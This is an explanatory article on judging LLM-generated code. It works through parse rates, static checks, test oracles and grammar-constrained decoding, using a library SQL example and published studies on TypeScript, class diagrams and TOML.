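# Syntactic validity and semantic correctness in the evaluation of generated code

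## What it means for generated code to be correct

People who evaluate code written by language models judge it by both syntactic validity and semantic correctness. Code is syntactically valid, or well-formed, if it obeys the grammar of its language. Stricter standards require it to use only tables, classes or functions that exist, and then to run without an error. The strictest, semantic correctness, requires it to do what the person who requested it asked for. The same outputs can score well under one standard and badly under another, so a published "accuracy" is hard to interpret without knowing which standard the evaluators applied.

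A small example is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. A library keeps its records in a database with two tables:

```
members(member_id, name)
loans(loan_id, member_id, book_id, borrowed_on)
```

Each row of the table `loans` records that one member borrowed one book on one date. A librarian gives a language model this description and asks it to "list the members who borrowed more than five books in 2025". The model should answer in SQL, the standard language for database queries. SQL is a domain-specific language (DSL), a small language built for one field.

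### Six answers to one request

Suppose the model answers six times. The first five outputs are these, with comment lines added to number them:

```sql
-- Output 1
SELECT name FROM members WHERE member_id IN
  (SELECT member_id FROM loans
   WHERE borrowed_on BETWEEN '2025-01-01' AND '2025-12-31'
   GROUP BY member_id HAVING COUNT(*) > 5;

-- Output 2
SELECT name FROM members WHERE member_id IN
  (SELECT member_id FROM borrowings
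   WHERE borrowed_on BETWEEN '2025-01-01' AND '2025-12-31'
   GROUP BY member_id HAVING COUNT(*) > 5);

-- Output 3
SELECT name FROM members WHERE member_id =
  (SELECT member_id FROM loans
   WHERE borrowed_on BETWEEN '2025-01-01' AND '2025-12-31'
   GROUP BY member_id HAVING COUNT(*) > 5);

-- Output 4
SELECT name FROM members WHERE member_id IN
  (SELECT member_id FROM loans
   GROUP BY member_id HAVING COUNT(*) > 5);

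-- Output 5
SELECT name FROM members WHERE member_id IN
  (SELECT member_id FROM loans
   WHERE borrowed_on BETWEEN '2025-01-01' AND '2025-12-31'
   GROUP BY member_id HAVING COUNT(*) > 5);
```

Output 6 is an exact copy of output 5 inside Markdown code fences, with a line containing three backticks and the word "sql" above it and a line of three backticks below. Markdown is a notation for formatting plain text, and chat programs display fenced code in a box.

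Output 5 is correct. Its inner query takes the loans dated 2025, groups them by member and keeps the members with more than five, and its outer query looks up their names. Output 1 is missing the last closing bracket. Output 2 refers to a table, `borrowings`, that the library does not have. Output 3 uses `=` instead of `IN`, and output 4 omits the condition on the year.

### Grammar, parser and syntax tree

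A grammar is a finite set of rules that determines which sequences of symbols belong to a language. One rule of SQL's grammar allows a query in brackets after the word `IN`, and it requires both brackets. A parser is a program that applies the grammar to a text and either rejects the text or builds a syntax tree, a nested structure that records which phrase is inside which. In the tree for output 5, the query on `loans` is inside the `IN` condition, which is inside the outer query.

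*The Parser Stage*, a chapter in the manual for the open-source database PostgreSQL, describes how a lexer splits a query into tokens, such as key words and identifiers, and grammar rules then assemble the tokens into a tree. Output 1 fails to parse because the semicolon comes before the bracket has closed.

Output 6 fails here too, though the query inside it is right, because a SQL statement can't begin with backticks. The query is valid if the evaluator strips the code fences before parsing, but the raw text produces a syntax error. Whether it is fair to strip the fences depends on how the output will be used. If a program sends the model's text straight to the database, the same error will occur in use. If a librarian copies the query out of a chat window, the error occurs only in the evaluation.

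Output 2 parses without error. PostgreSQL's grammar stage does not consult the system catalogs, the tables where the database records what it contains. According to a comment in the source file *parser.c*, basic parsing has to work even inside an aborted transaction, so the grammar may not access any table. The parser therefore accepts `borrowings` as an identifier just as it accepts `loans`, which illustrates a general limit of grammars.

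### Static checks and the domain model

Output 2 fails at a second stage, which PostgreSQL calls the transformation process. This stage takes the finished tree, identifies the tables, functions and operators the query refers to, and adds the data types of columns and results. Because `borrowings` does not exist, the query fails before it reads any loans.

Programmers call the rules behind this stage static semantics because a tool can apply them without running the code. A static check is any check that doesn't require running the code, such as parsing, name resolution, type checking, or comparison with a schema.

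To check names, a tool needs a list of the names that exist. Here the list comes from the database schema, which defines two tables, their columns, the type of each column and the rule that every loan belongs to a member. The schema is an example of a domain model, which defines the classes, attributes, relations and rules that code in a given domain may refer to. Code conforms to the domain model if it uses only what the model defines, in the ways the model allows. Output 2 does not conform because it uses something the schema does not define. A query that compared `borrowed_on` with the number 5 would not conform either, because the column holds dates.

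Engineers who describe software in diagrams or specialised modelling languages rely on a metamodel, a model that defines what other models may contain. A metamodel for the library might define a class Member, a class Loan and a relation that ties each loan to exactly one member. A model with a Borrowing object would not conform, and neither would a model in which two members share a loan. The schema and the metamodel play the same role in evaluation, because a checker compares the generated code with what they define. Findings about invented table names therefore carry over naturally to invented classes.

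Error codes do not always distinguish these stages. PostgreSQL gives a syntax error the code 42601 and a missing table the code 42P01. The first two characters denote the class, so both errors belong to "Syntax Error or Access Rule Violation". An evaluation script that sorts failures by class alone would group outputs 1 and 2 together, and the model would appear to have made two syntax errors when one of them was a reference to a missing table.

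### Execution, and the meaning of a query that runs

Output 3 parses, and every name in it exists, but it uses an equals sign to compare `member_id` with the result of an inner query that may return many rows. PostgreSQL raises an error if a subquery in that position returns more than one row, and treats the result as null, SQL's marker for a missing value, if it returns none. So the query fails only when at least two members qualify. With exactly one it returns the right name, and with none it correctly returns an empty list.

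MySQL's *Subquery Errors* documents the same dependence on the data. SQLite, a small database engine that many applications embed, instead uses the first row of the subquery as its value, so output 3 runs without error but lists one member where it should list several. An execution check, which accepts any code that runs without error, can therefore accept or reject the same query depending on the engine and the rows in the test database.

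Output 4 runs everywhere, and it lists the members with more than five loans in total, over all the years on record. Programming-language theory has long distinguished syntax, the form of a program, from semantics, the meaning of a well-formed one. *Meaningful Modeling* (Harel and Rumpe, 2004) splits the definition of a language into three parts: the syntax, a semantic domain of possible meanings, and a mapping M that sends each legal expression to an element of that domain. For simple arithmetic, the domain can be the natural numbers, with M("42") = 42 and M(a "+" b) = M(a) + M(b). For SQL, the meaning of a query can be the function from the contents of a database to a table of results. Outputs 4 and 5 then have different functions as their meanings, and both are valid SQL. The fault in output 4 appears only when someone compares its meaning with the one the librarian had in mind. Semantic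 correctness depends on this comparison, and the definition of SQL supplies only the query's meaning.

Harel and Rumpe wrote about the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a family of diagram notations for software design, because modelling researchers had been using "semantics" to mean several different things. Some meant the metamodel. Others meant the constraints that a grammar leaves out, such as consistent variable types, which the UML standard itself called "static semantics". Still others meant a system's behaviour or the ability to run. Harel and Rumpe rejected all of these definitions. A metamodel and its constraints only narrow the set of legal expressions, and a diagram of a database's structure has a meaning although nobody can execute it. The distinction matters in practice because when a paper on generated models reports "semantic validity", the check may be for conformance to a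 metamodel, and output 4 would pass the equivalent check for SQL.

### Intent and oracle

The intent is what the requester wanted the code to do. In *Can NMT Understand Me?*, a study of a model that translates English descriptions into assembly code, Liguori, Improta and colleagues (2022) use "intent" to mean the description itself. They deliberately reworded the descriptions, for instance by deleting the verbs, so a snippet could be right for the altered description but wrong for the original. They note that any judgment of semantic correctness therefore depends on which description the judge uses as the reference.

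The librarian's request is ambiguous even as originally worded. It doesn't specify whether a member who took out the same novel six times in 2025 borrowed six books or one. Output 5 counts loans, so it returns six, while a query with `COUNT(DISTINCT book_id)` would return one. The example assumes that the librarian means loans. Someone has to settle such points before calling a query wrong, and two evaluators who settle them differently will disagree about the code even if both have read it correctly.

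*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour, and traces the term to William Howden's work of 1978. For the library, the oracle could be a list of expected names, a trusted query run on the same data, or the librarian reading the result. The paper also posits a ground-truth oracle that always gives the right answer, though nobody has one except in trivial cases. A real oracle is sound if it accepts only outputs that the ground truth accepts, and complete if it accepts all of them. An unsound oracle therefore accepts some incorrect outputs, and an incomplete one rejects some correct ones.

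Checking for crashes is also an oracle, and the same survey classes it as implicit because it needs no knowledge of the task. It can catch output 3 but cannot catch output 4. Even an oracle that compares rows catches output 4 only if the test data include a member with more than five loans in total but five or fewer in 2025.

When the data includes such a member and at least two members who do qualify, and the engine is PostgreSQL, the checks sort the six outputs as follows.

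| Output | Parser | Names and types | Execution | Comparison of rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Missing bracket | rejects | | | |
| 2. Absent table | accepts | rejects | | |
| 3. Several rows for one value | accepts | accepts | rejects | |
| 4. Loans from every year | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| 5. Right query | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 6. Right query in fences, raw text | rejects | | | |
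| 6. The same, fences stripped | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |

### Precision and recall

Two fractions describe how well a quick check approximates the reference judgement. Here the reference is a person who ignores the fences, so outputs 5 and 6 are correct, and the check is a parser that receives the raw text.

Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct. The parser accepts outputs 2, 3, 4 and 5, but only output 5 is correct, so its precision is 25%.

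Recall is the share of correct outputs that the check accepts. The parser accepts one of the two correct outputs, so its recall is 50%.

Stripping the fences first raises precision to 2/5 and recall to 2/2 without changing the grammar or the model. In Barr and colleagues' terms, a sound check has 100% precision and a complete check has 100% recall.

Simple rates over all outputs don't show which outputs pass each check. On the raw text, the parse rate is 4/6 and the execution rate is 2/6. The correctness rate by the reference judgement is also 2/6, but outputs 4 and 5 run, while outputs 5 and 6 are correct.

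### Who judges, and what the judge demands

An evaluation is automatic if a program judges the code and manual if a person does. Either kind can be lenient or strict, depending on what the judge requires. The two distinctions are easy to confuse because the most common automatic check is a parser, while people usually read for meaning.

Human evaluation can be lenient if it checks only syntax. In the assembly-code study, Liguori and colleagues judged all 305 outputs on the unaltered test set by hand. They found that 270 snippets (88.52%) obeyed the rules of the language, but only 70 (22.95%) translated the description exactly. The model was small, so these figures don't indicate how current systems perform. But the same judges assessed the same snippets both times, so the gap comes entirely from the different criteria.

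Automated checks of generated code can be stricter than most human readers. *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 18 domain-specific languages, checks separately whether the code is syntactically valid and whether it does the task. For Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, the second check simulates the generated circuit on a testbench, a program that feeds it input signals and examines the outputs. For Lean, a language for mathematical proofs, a proof checker has to accept the whole proof with no step left as a placeholder.

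In the same benchmark, Zhou and colleagues count an output as passing on syntax if the language's own tool accepts it, but the tools check different things. A parser checks outputs in jq, a language for filtering structured data, whereas outputs in Cypher, a language for querying graph databases, have to run on a live database. A Cypher query that parses and then crashes therefore counts as a syntax failure, while a jq filter with the same kind of fault passes. A mean across the 18 languages combines results from these different checks.

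The benchmark's evaluation also included a manual review of 20 outputs per language to see whether the automatic checkers' verdicts matched the intent of the task. Doubtful cases were recorded, but no results were overturned. A sample of this size can expose a badly broken checker but is too small to estimate the error rate of a decent one. If a checker errs on one output in ten, a random sample of 20 has about a 12% chance of including none of its mistakes.

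## What a parser checks and what it cannot see

Of the four checks in the library example, parsing is the easiest to run, because it needs only the generated text and a grammar, with no database, test data or reference answer. Many evaluations of generated code therefore report a parse rate, the share of outputs that parse, and a few report no stricter measure.

### From reply to verdict

A chat model rarely returns bare code. When asked for the library query, it may write an opening sentence, a fenced code block and a note about the dates. The evaluation script has to extract the code, and any extraction rule can fail. A script that takes the first fenced block grades the wrong draft if the model wrote a query and then added a corrected version below it. A script that looks for a closing fence finds none if the reply was cut off at the length limit. These failures can lower the model's parse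 rate even when its SQL is fine.

The extracted text goes to the lexer, which usually discards spaces and comments and turns `COUNT(*) > 5;` into seven tokens. A lexer rejects some text by itself, for instance a date with no closing quotation mark, but its main job is to determine what kind of token each group of characters is. For names, the rule is usually short. Wegstein, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (1960), in *Report on the Algorithmic Language ALGOL 60*, which defined an early programming language, gave it like this:

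```
<identifier> ::= <letter> | <identifier> <letter> | <identifier> <digit>
```

The sign `::=` means "can consist of" and `|` means "or". An identifier is a letter, or a shorter identifier with one more letter or digit at its end, so `V17a` is an identifier and `17V` is not.

The parser then tries to match the tokens to the grammar. Grammars for programming languages are nearly always context-free, which means that every rule has a single phrase type on its left and that the rule applies wherever this phrase type occurs, whatever stands around it. Two rules are enough for a small fragment of SQL:

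```
<query>  ::= SELECT <identifier> FROM <identifier> <filter>
<filter> ::= <empty> | WHERE <identifier> IN ( <query> )
```

Suppose a model writes `SELECT name FROM members WHERE member_id IN (SELECT member_id FROM loans;`. The parser matches the outer query up to the opening bracket and starts a second query inside it. After `loans`, the inner query can either continue, for example with a `WHERE` clause, or end with a closing bracket. The next token is a semicolon, so the parser rejects the text and reports the semicolon's position.

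When a parser rejects a query, it reports the position where the text stopped being the beginning of any legal query. The mistake may be much earlier. If a model writes one opening bracket too many on the first line of a long query, the parser may not report an error until the end. When parsing succeeds, the parser returns a syntax tree, but most evaluation scripts discard the tree and record only that the output parsed.

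### Why a grammar cannot require a declaration

Both rules above accept any identifier after `FROM`. The University of Potsdam's compiler lecture slides, *Symbol & Scope*, divide the work on names into three parts. Lexical analysis determines what a name looks like, syntactic analysis determines where it may appear, and a later stage, symbol analysis, connects each use of a name with its definition. According to the slides, context-free grammars are too weak for symbol analysis.

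In defining ALGOL 60, Wegstein and colleagues gave the form of identifiers as a grammar rule, but they stated in prose, under the heading "Semantics", that one identifier cannot denote two different quantities in overlapping parts of a program. Two years later, the *Revised Report on the Algorithmic Language Algol 60*, by Backus, Bauer and colleagues, corrected errors and ambiguities but left this restriction in prose. The same year, Robert Floyd proved in *On the nonexistence of a phrase structure grammar for ALGOL 60* that no grammar of the kind used in these reports could define the whole language.

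Okhotin, in *Describing the syntax of programming languages using conjunctive and Boolean grammars*, translates Floyd's example into C. The program declares a variable and then assigns the variable to itself, and its name consists only of the letter x:

```
main() { int xxx; xxx = xxx; }
```

A program of this shape is valid only if all three names have the same length, because otherwise the assignment uses an undeclared variable. If a context-free grammar generated exactly the valid C programs, then the valid programs of this shape, with names of any length, would also have a context-free grammar. This follows from formal-language theory because a finite-state machine can recognise the shape.

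This smaller grammar has a fixed number of phrase types, so if the names are long enough, the syntax tree is deep enough that some phrase contains another of its own type. The outer phrase consists of the inner one with extra text on its left, its right, or both. Since the two phrases have the same type, the grammar also generates the text with those extra pieces repeated any number of times.

The pieces cannot contain any of the fixed text, such as `int` or the equals sign, because repeating it would break the program's form. Each piece is therefore a run of x's from a single name. Repeating the two pieces lengthens at most two of the three names and leaves at least one unchanged. The names no longer match, so the grammar generates an invalid program, which contradicts the assumption.

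Okhotin gives further conditions that a context-free grammar cannot enforce. One is that calls to two functions have as many arguments as their declarations. Another is that two names over a two-letter alphabet are identical, which cannot be enforced even by requiring a text to satisfy a finite set of context-free grammars. Van Wijngaarden's two-level grammars are more powerful, but they can simulate any computer program, so they are of little use for describing syntax. Okhotin instead adds "and" and "not" to ordinary grammar rules and uses them to write a complete grammar for a small language with one data type, including the rule that names must be declared before use. Parsing with the first version of this grammar takes time proportional to the fourth power of the program's length in the worst case, and a rewritten version reduces this to the square. Compilers mostly still use a context-free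 grammar followed by separate checks on names and types.

The proof depends on an unlimited supply of names, but the library has only two tables. An evaluator could write a rule that allows only `members` or `loans` after `FROM`, and a parser with that rule would reject output 2, the query on the absent table `borrowings`. But the evaluator would need a new grammar for every database, and a query can also introduce its own names, as in `FROM loans AS l`. Floyd's argument applies again once a model is allowed to invent names and refer back to them.

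### What a successful parse is worth

Code has to parse before it can run, and it normally has to run before it can do what someone asked. If this holds for every output, the correct outputs are a subset of the outputs that parse. The parser then has no false rejections, because every output that it rejects really is wrong. It has false acceptances, and their number follows from two rates. Let p be the parse rate and c the correctness rate, both as shares of all outputs. The chance that an output is correct, given that it parses, is

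```
P(correct | parses) = P(correct and parses) / P(parses)
                    = P(correct) / P(parses)
                    = c / p
```

Let p be the share of outputs that parse and c the share that are correct. If every correct output parses, then incorrect outputs that parse make up p − c of all outputs, and the share of parsing outputs that are correct is c/p. For the assembly-code snippets that Liguori and colleagues judged by hand, c/p is 26%.

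Discarding outputs that fail to parse multiplies the share of correct outputs by 1/p, where p is the parse rate. This doubles the share for a model whose outputs parse half the time, but raises it only from 60% to 61.2% for a model whose outputs parse 98% of the time. When the parse rate is high, filtering therefore changes little, and the evaluator has only an upper limit on the correctness rate.

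### Correct code that fails to parse

The assumption that every correct output parses depends on the parser as well as the code, and it fails if the parser rejects code that works. Let c be the share of all outputs that are correct, p the share that parse, and r the share that are correct but do not parse. The chance that a parsed output is correct is then (c − r)/p.

Output 6, the fenced query in the library example, is such a case. On the raw text, c/p is (2/6)/(4/6), or one half, but counting the parser's precision directly gives one quarter. The corrected formula, with r = 1/6, also gives one quarter. Stripping the fences makes r zero, and c/p then equals the precision of 2/5. A correctness rate above the parse rate proves that r is positive, but when the correctness rate is lower, as here, r may be zero or positive.

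Some grammars cover only part of a language, because whoever wrote them needed only that part or found the rest too hard. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a checker that handles the syntax and types of a subset of TypeScript, a typed form of JavaScript. The checker rejected 982 (23%) of 4,231 programs that the small model Gemma-2-2B had written and the official TypeScript compiler had accepted. This checker does more than parse, but an incomplete grammar produces false rejections in the same way.

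A parser for the wrong version or dialect causes similar trouble. MySQL allows backticks around table names, but PostgreSQL treats them as a syntax error. Biagiola and colleagues use Java 8 and Java 25 to show that version mismatches can go in either direction. Since Java 25 is backward-compatible, a Java 8 parser rejects some correct Java 25 programs, while a Java 25 parser accepts some programs that a project still on Java 8 cannot compile. In the first case, the correct programs are no longer a subset of those that parse. In the second, c/p remains exact but is lower than it would be with the right parser, because the parser accepts more incorrect programs.

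Tree-sitter, an error-tolerant parsing library that several code editors use for highlighting, returns a tree for any input and marks the parts it could not match as error nodes. It does this because an editor has to display a program while someone is still typing it. A script that counts every returned tree as a success will find a parse rate of 100%, so the evaluator has to check the tree for error nodes.

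Even strict parsers differ in what they enforce. Python's `ast.parse` accepts a `return` statement outside any function because the grammar allows it, but `compile` reports a syntax error. Two papers could therefore report different parse rates for the same Python outputs, depending on which function they used.

### How few errors are syntactic

Most faulty programs in widely used languages parse. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) had six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters write TypeScript for HumanEval and MBPP, two standard sets of short programming tasks. On average, 6% of the compilation errors were syntax errors, and the other 94% came from type checks. Only 3.5% of the functional errors were syntactic.

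In one example, a function has converted a text into a number called `num` and has reached the unfinished call `parseInt(num`, where `parseInt` expects a text. Of five candidate continuations, the grammar rules out only the semicolon. It allows `ber`, which turns the name into the undeclared `number`; `()`, which calls a number as if it were a function; and `, 10`, which leaves a number where `parseInt` needs a text. CodeLlama 34B chose `, 10`. Only `.toString()` leads to a program that compiles.

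Mündler and colleagues generated 636 programs per model for HumanEval, four for each of 159 tasks. They report the number of compilation errors both including and excluding syntax errors, and the parse rates follow from these counts. The last column is c/p, where a program counts as correct if it passes the unit tests.

| Model | Syntax errors in 636 programs | Parse rate | Passed the tests | Passed, given that it parses |
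|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11 | 98.3% | 29.1% | 29.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4 | 99.4% | 56.6% | 57.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2 | 99.7% | 69.5% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 1 | 99.8% | 68.9% | 69.0% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 15 | 97.6% | 41.0% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0 | 100% | 79.6% | 79.6% |

The parse rates are within 2.5 percentage points of each other, while the pass rates range from 29% to 80%. Gemma 2 2B has a higher parse rate than CodeLlama 34B but a much lower pass rate. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones make even fewer syntax errors in a language like TypeScript. Syntax errors can be much more common in a little-known DSL, as the next experiments show.

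### Decoding under a grammar

An evaluator who controls the model can prevent syntax errors. A language model generates text one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary. These tokens need not match the lexer's, and one may be only part of a name. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token, and a sampler draws one. In constrained decoding, the sampler rejects a drawn token that would make it impossible to finish the text as a syntactically valid program. It then sets that token's probability to zero, rescales the others and draws again. It accepts the end-of-output token only when the text is already a complete program.

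The test needs more than an ordinary parser, which only determines whether a finished text belongs to the language L. Mündler and colleagues define the prefix language of L as

```
Lᵖ = { s : there is some s′ such that s followed by s′ is in L }
```

and the program that tests membership in it is a completion engine. The guarantee follows by induction. The empty text belongs to Lᵖ, each accepted token keeps the text in Lᵖ, and generation ends only when the text is in L. So if the generation ends at all, the output parses.

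Mündler and colleagues found that, with Gemma 2 2B on HumanEval, the first token drawn passed the test in 99.4% of steps. Drawing and testing one token at a time also saved a great deal of computation. When they tested the whole vocabulary at every step, as earlier systems do, their type-aware engine exceeded its five-minute limit on every task.

In the library example, a SQL grammar would block the semicolon in output 1, and the model would probably close the bracket instead and get the query right. The grammar would also block the backticks in output 6. It would not change outputs 2, 3 and 4, because an absent table, an equals sign and a missing year all fit the grammar. All six outputs would then parse, but only three would be correct.

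With p = 1, c/p equals c. The parse rate now reflects the decoding software and is no longer evidence about the model.

*Using Grammar Masking to Ensure Syntactic Validity in LLM-based Modeling Tasks* (Netz, Reimer and Rumpe, 2024) is an early demonstration of grammar masking with domain-specific languages. Small models were asked to turn descriptions of software systems into class diagrams in CD4A, a textual notation with its own grammar. The sampler used an Earley parser, which keeps a list of every grammar rule it might be partway through. The parser predicts which rules could begin at the current point, scans the next symbol to keep only the rules that match it, and completes a rule when its last part has matched. The list determines which symbols can come next, and the sampler drops every token that does not fit.

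| Model | Parsed, unconstrained | Parsed, with grammar masking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 416 of 991 (42.0%) | 918 of 991 (92.6%) |
| Phi-3 Mini | 357 of 976 (36.6%) | 849 of 976 (87.0%) |
| Mistral 7B | 190 of 905 (21.0%) | 836 of 905 (92.4%) |
| Gemma 7B | 2 of 658 (0.3%) | 612 of 658 (93.0%) |

Without masking, the four models' parse rates differed sharply, and Gemma produced only two well-formed diagrams in 658 attempts. With masking, Gemma had the highest parse rate. The number of attempts varies because the table leaves out runs that reached the token limit. There were 1,000 tasks, so counting the missing runs as failures, Gemma's masked rate could be as low as 61%. Netz and colleagues could not constrain GPT-4o because it is a closed model. It produced 76 parseable diagrams in 100 attempts.

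The masked rates stay below 100% for reasons that have little to do with what the models had learned about class diagrams. A model sometimes repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, and a text that breaks off in the middle does not parse. Netz and colleagues had also translated the grammar from one format into another, and the translation did not treat all keywords as reserved. The masked models could therefore write a list of values after the word `enum`, which the translated grammar accepted as a function call and the real parser rejected. One of the grammar's own rules let a modifier, such as a slash, occur any number of times, and a model used it to write a comment, which begins with two slashes, where the language allows none. People had apparently never run into this loophole, but sampling thousands of programs from a model will expose such errors in a grammar.

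Masking can also change what the diagrams mean. Netz and colleagues noticed no systematic loss of content, though they did not analyse the meaning in depth. Llama 3's unconstrained diagrams had on average 0.22 associations, which are loose links between classes, and 5.67 compositions, which tie a part to a whole. Its masked diagrams had 5.81 of each. Their explanation is that the sampler, which favours long tokens, treated "composition" and "association" as equally likely because both words have eleven letters. The parser accepts both the masked and the unconstrained diagrams, even though the added associations change the meaning.

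### Constraints that exclude valid code

Grammar masking does not prevent type errors, which make up the large majority of compilation errors in TypeScript. Mündler and colleagues therefore built a completion engine that also tracks declared names and their types, and searches for a chain of operations that could turn a half-written expression into one of the required type. For example, after `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number, it finds that `.toString()` would produce the string that `parseInt` requires. This type-constrained decoding reduced compilation errors by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP when the models wrote programs from scratch. Removing every syntax error would have reduced them by 9.0% and 4.8%. The share of programs that passed the tests rose by a relative 3.5% on average, and for CodeLlama 34B on HumanEval it rose from 41.0% to 43.4%.

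Biagiola and colleagues tried the same engine on the same six models and got the opposite result. They generated each HumanEval program ten times at each of three temperatures (the temperature controls how often a model picks less probable tokens), with and without the constraint, and allowed 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens per program. These are the averages for temperature 0.1:

| Model | Compiled, constrained | Compiled, unconstrained | Passed tests, constrained | Passed tests, unconstrained |
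|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.7% | 91.8% | 32.0% | 35.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.7% | 92.6% | 50.5% | 58.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 94.6% | 98.3% | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 90.9% | 98.1% | 72.3% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 95.6% | 98.3% | 68.0% | 74.8% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 94.9% | 92.6% | 46.5% | 50.3% |

CodeLlama-34B is the clearest example of how a lenient measure can mislead. The constraint raised its compile rate from 92.6% to 94.9% but lowered its pass rate from 50.3% to 46.5%. By the same formula used for parsing, a program that compiled had a 54% chance of passing the tests without the constraint and a 49% chance with it. An evaluator who looked only at the compile rate would have wrongly recommended the constraint. For four of the other models, the constraint lowered both rates, because Biagiola and colleagues count an output that runs out of time as a failure and record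 whether the unfinished program compiles, which it usually does not.

They blame gaps in the engine, which does not cover all of TypeScript. In particular, it rejects forward references, which are calls to a function that the program defines further down. In one HumanEval task, the program must count the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. Without the constraint, Gemma-2-2B wrote a loop that called `isPalindrome` and defined that function below it, which is legal and correct. Under the constraint, it could write `is` but could not continue to a name that was not yet defined, so it completed the name as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. It then wrote the palindrome test in a helper function that nothing calls. The result compiles but gives wrong counts. In other runs, after the same detour, the model repeated one piece of text until the budget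 ran out.

To test this explanation, Biagiola and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to programs generated with and without the constraint. At temperature 0.1, constrained programs were significantly less probable in about 22% of tasks, averaged over models and benchmarks, and significantly more probable in under 2%. The difference disappeared when they looked only at tasks that Gemma-2-2B solved both with and without the constraint. This fits the idea that the constraint does harm when it forces the model away from the program it would have written. Budget overruns account for much of the harm, but not all. Qwen-2.5-32B lost ten points on HumanEval, though only 3.5% of its constrained outputs exceeded the budget.

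The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because they applied the constraint differently. Mündler and colleagues wanted to imitate an engine that covers the whole language, so they first let the model write freely, kept every program that compiled, and used the constraint only to regenerate the rest. A program that doesn't compile can't pass the tests, so this procedure can't lower the pass rate. Biagiola and colleagues imposed the constraint from the first token, which could also spoil good programs that used forward references. An incomplete engine is therefore safer when used only to replace programs that fail to compile.

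Biagiola and colleagues also tried to adapt the model to the engine. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-32B further by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each program the engine accepted and 0 otherwise. On HumanEval, constrained Qwen-2.5-32B improved from 72.3% to 77.6%, still short of the 82.0% it reached without the constraint. The constrained and unconstrained settings became equivalent for Gemma-2-2B, but mainly because the unconstrained model got worse. Its compile rate rose from 91.8% to 97.9%, while its pass rate fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. This is roughly what one should expect, since the reward went to any program with acceptable types, whether or not it solved the task.

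Constraining a model's output to a grammar can help if the grammar accepts all valid output. Biagiola and colleagues wrote a grammar that accepts every legal document in TOML, a simple notation for configuration files. The constraint raised the share of documents that exactly matched a reference from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma-2-2B and from 40.3% to 41.3% for Qwen-2.5-32B. The share stayed at 62.5% for Qwen-3-Coder-Next, which has 80 billion parameters. The gain shrinks as models get better at the syntax because there are fewer errors to prevent. Without the constraint, about four in ten documents by Gemma-2-2B failed to parse, against one in ten by Qwen-2.5-32B.

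Even this complete grammar did not bring the parse rate to 100%. TOML forbids defining the same key twice, and a context-free grammar cannot enforce that rule, just as it cannot enforce declarations. Of 1,000 documents that Qwen-2.5-32B generated without constraints, 102 failed to parse, 66 of them because of conflicting keys. With the grammar, 6.6% still failed, the same share that had failed because of conflicting keys without it.

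Then they removed small parts of the grammar to see how much could be missing before a model's score dropped. Forbidding comments or dotted keys such as `a.b.c`, a shorthand for nested tables, made no difference. Forbidding the optional space before an equals sign, a change to a single symbol in one rule, lowered Gemma-2-2B's score from 48.1% to 28.6%. The 80-billion-parameter model fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, and nearly all its outputs exceeded the budget. Qwen-2.5-32B's score hardly changed. The size of the excluded part evidently doesn't predict the harm well. A constraint lowers a model's score when it forbids something the model habitually writes, and two of these three models habitually put a space before the equals sign.

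A complete constrained-decoding engine is feasible for TOML but hardly feasible for a large language with a rich type system. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) notes that the compiler-related code for Rust, a systems programming language with strict memory rules, runs to more than 600,000 lines, and that existing constrained-decoding systems enforce only syntax or a restricted part of typing. These systems also need the model's token probabilities, which the companies behind most leading models do not offer. The paper's method instead completes each unfinished program with placeholders, runs the ordinary compiler on the result and gives the model the error message. The model can then go back and correct its text, whereas a constraint only blocks the next token without explanation. In tests with seven models on Rust tasks, this method reduced compilation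 errors and improved functional correctness in most combinations of model and task, compared with giving the model the compiler's messages only after it had finished.

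## Checks between parsing and running: names, types and the domain model

A checker that has access to the declared names, their types, or the rules of the domain model can find many faults in a program's text that a grammar cannot rule out. It needs no test data and does not run unknown code. It accepts fewer wrong programs than a parser does, but it does not compare the program with the request, so it still accepts a program that respects every declaration but solves a different problem.

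### What each check needs and what it misses

The library database supplies an example for each check. The table assumes that `member_id` and `book_id` both hold integers.

| Check | What it needs besides the text | What it rejects, for example | What it misses, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name resolution | The declarations in the program, its libraries and the schema | A query on `borrowings` | A query on `members` that should use `loans` |
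| Type checking | The type of each name and the types each operator accepts | `borrowed_on > 5` | `member_id = book_id` |
| Schema validation | The tables with their columns, or the permitted fields of a document | `SELECT borrowed_on FROM members` | Output 4, which omits the year |
| Metamodel conformance | Classes, attributes, relations, multiplicities and written constraints | A loan with two members | A loan with the wrong member |

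A name resolver walks through the syntax tree, records each declaration and its scope, and looks up every use of a name in that record. In Cypher, the graph query language, the resolver has to update the record clause by clause, because a variable stays in scope after a `WITH` clause only if the clause passes it on. *Graph-Aware Fuzzing for Graph Database Management Systems* (2026) treats this rule as a separate layer of validity, next to grammar, schema and types. A resolver cannot detect a name that exists but is the wrong one, and models choose such names even with the whole schema in the prompt. In *KG2Cypher* (2026), a model asked about a particular broadcast episode could choose the relation that holds the number of episodes.

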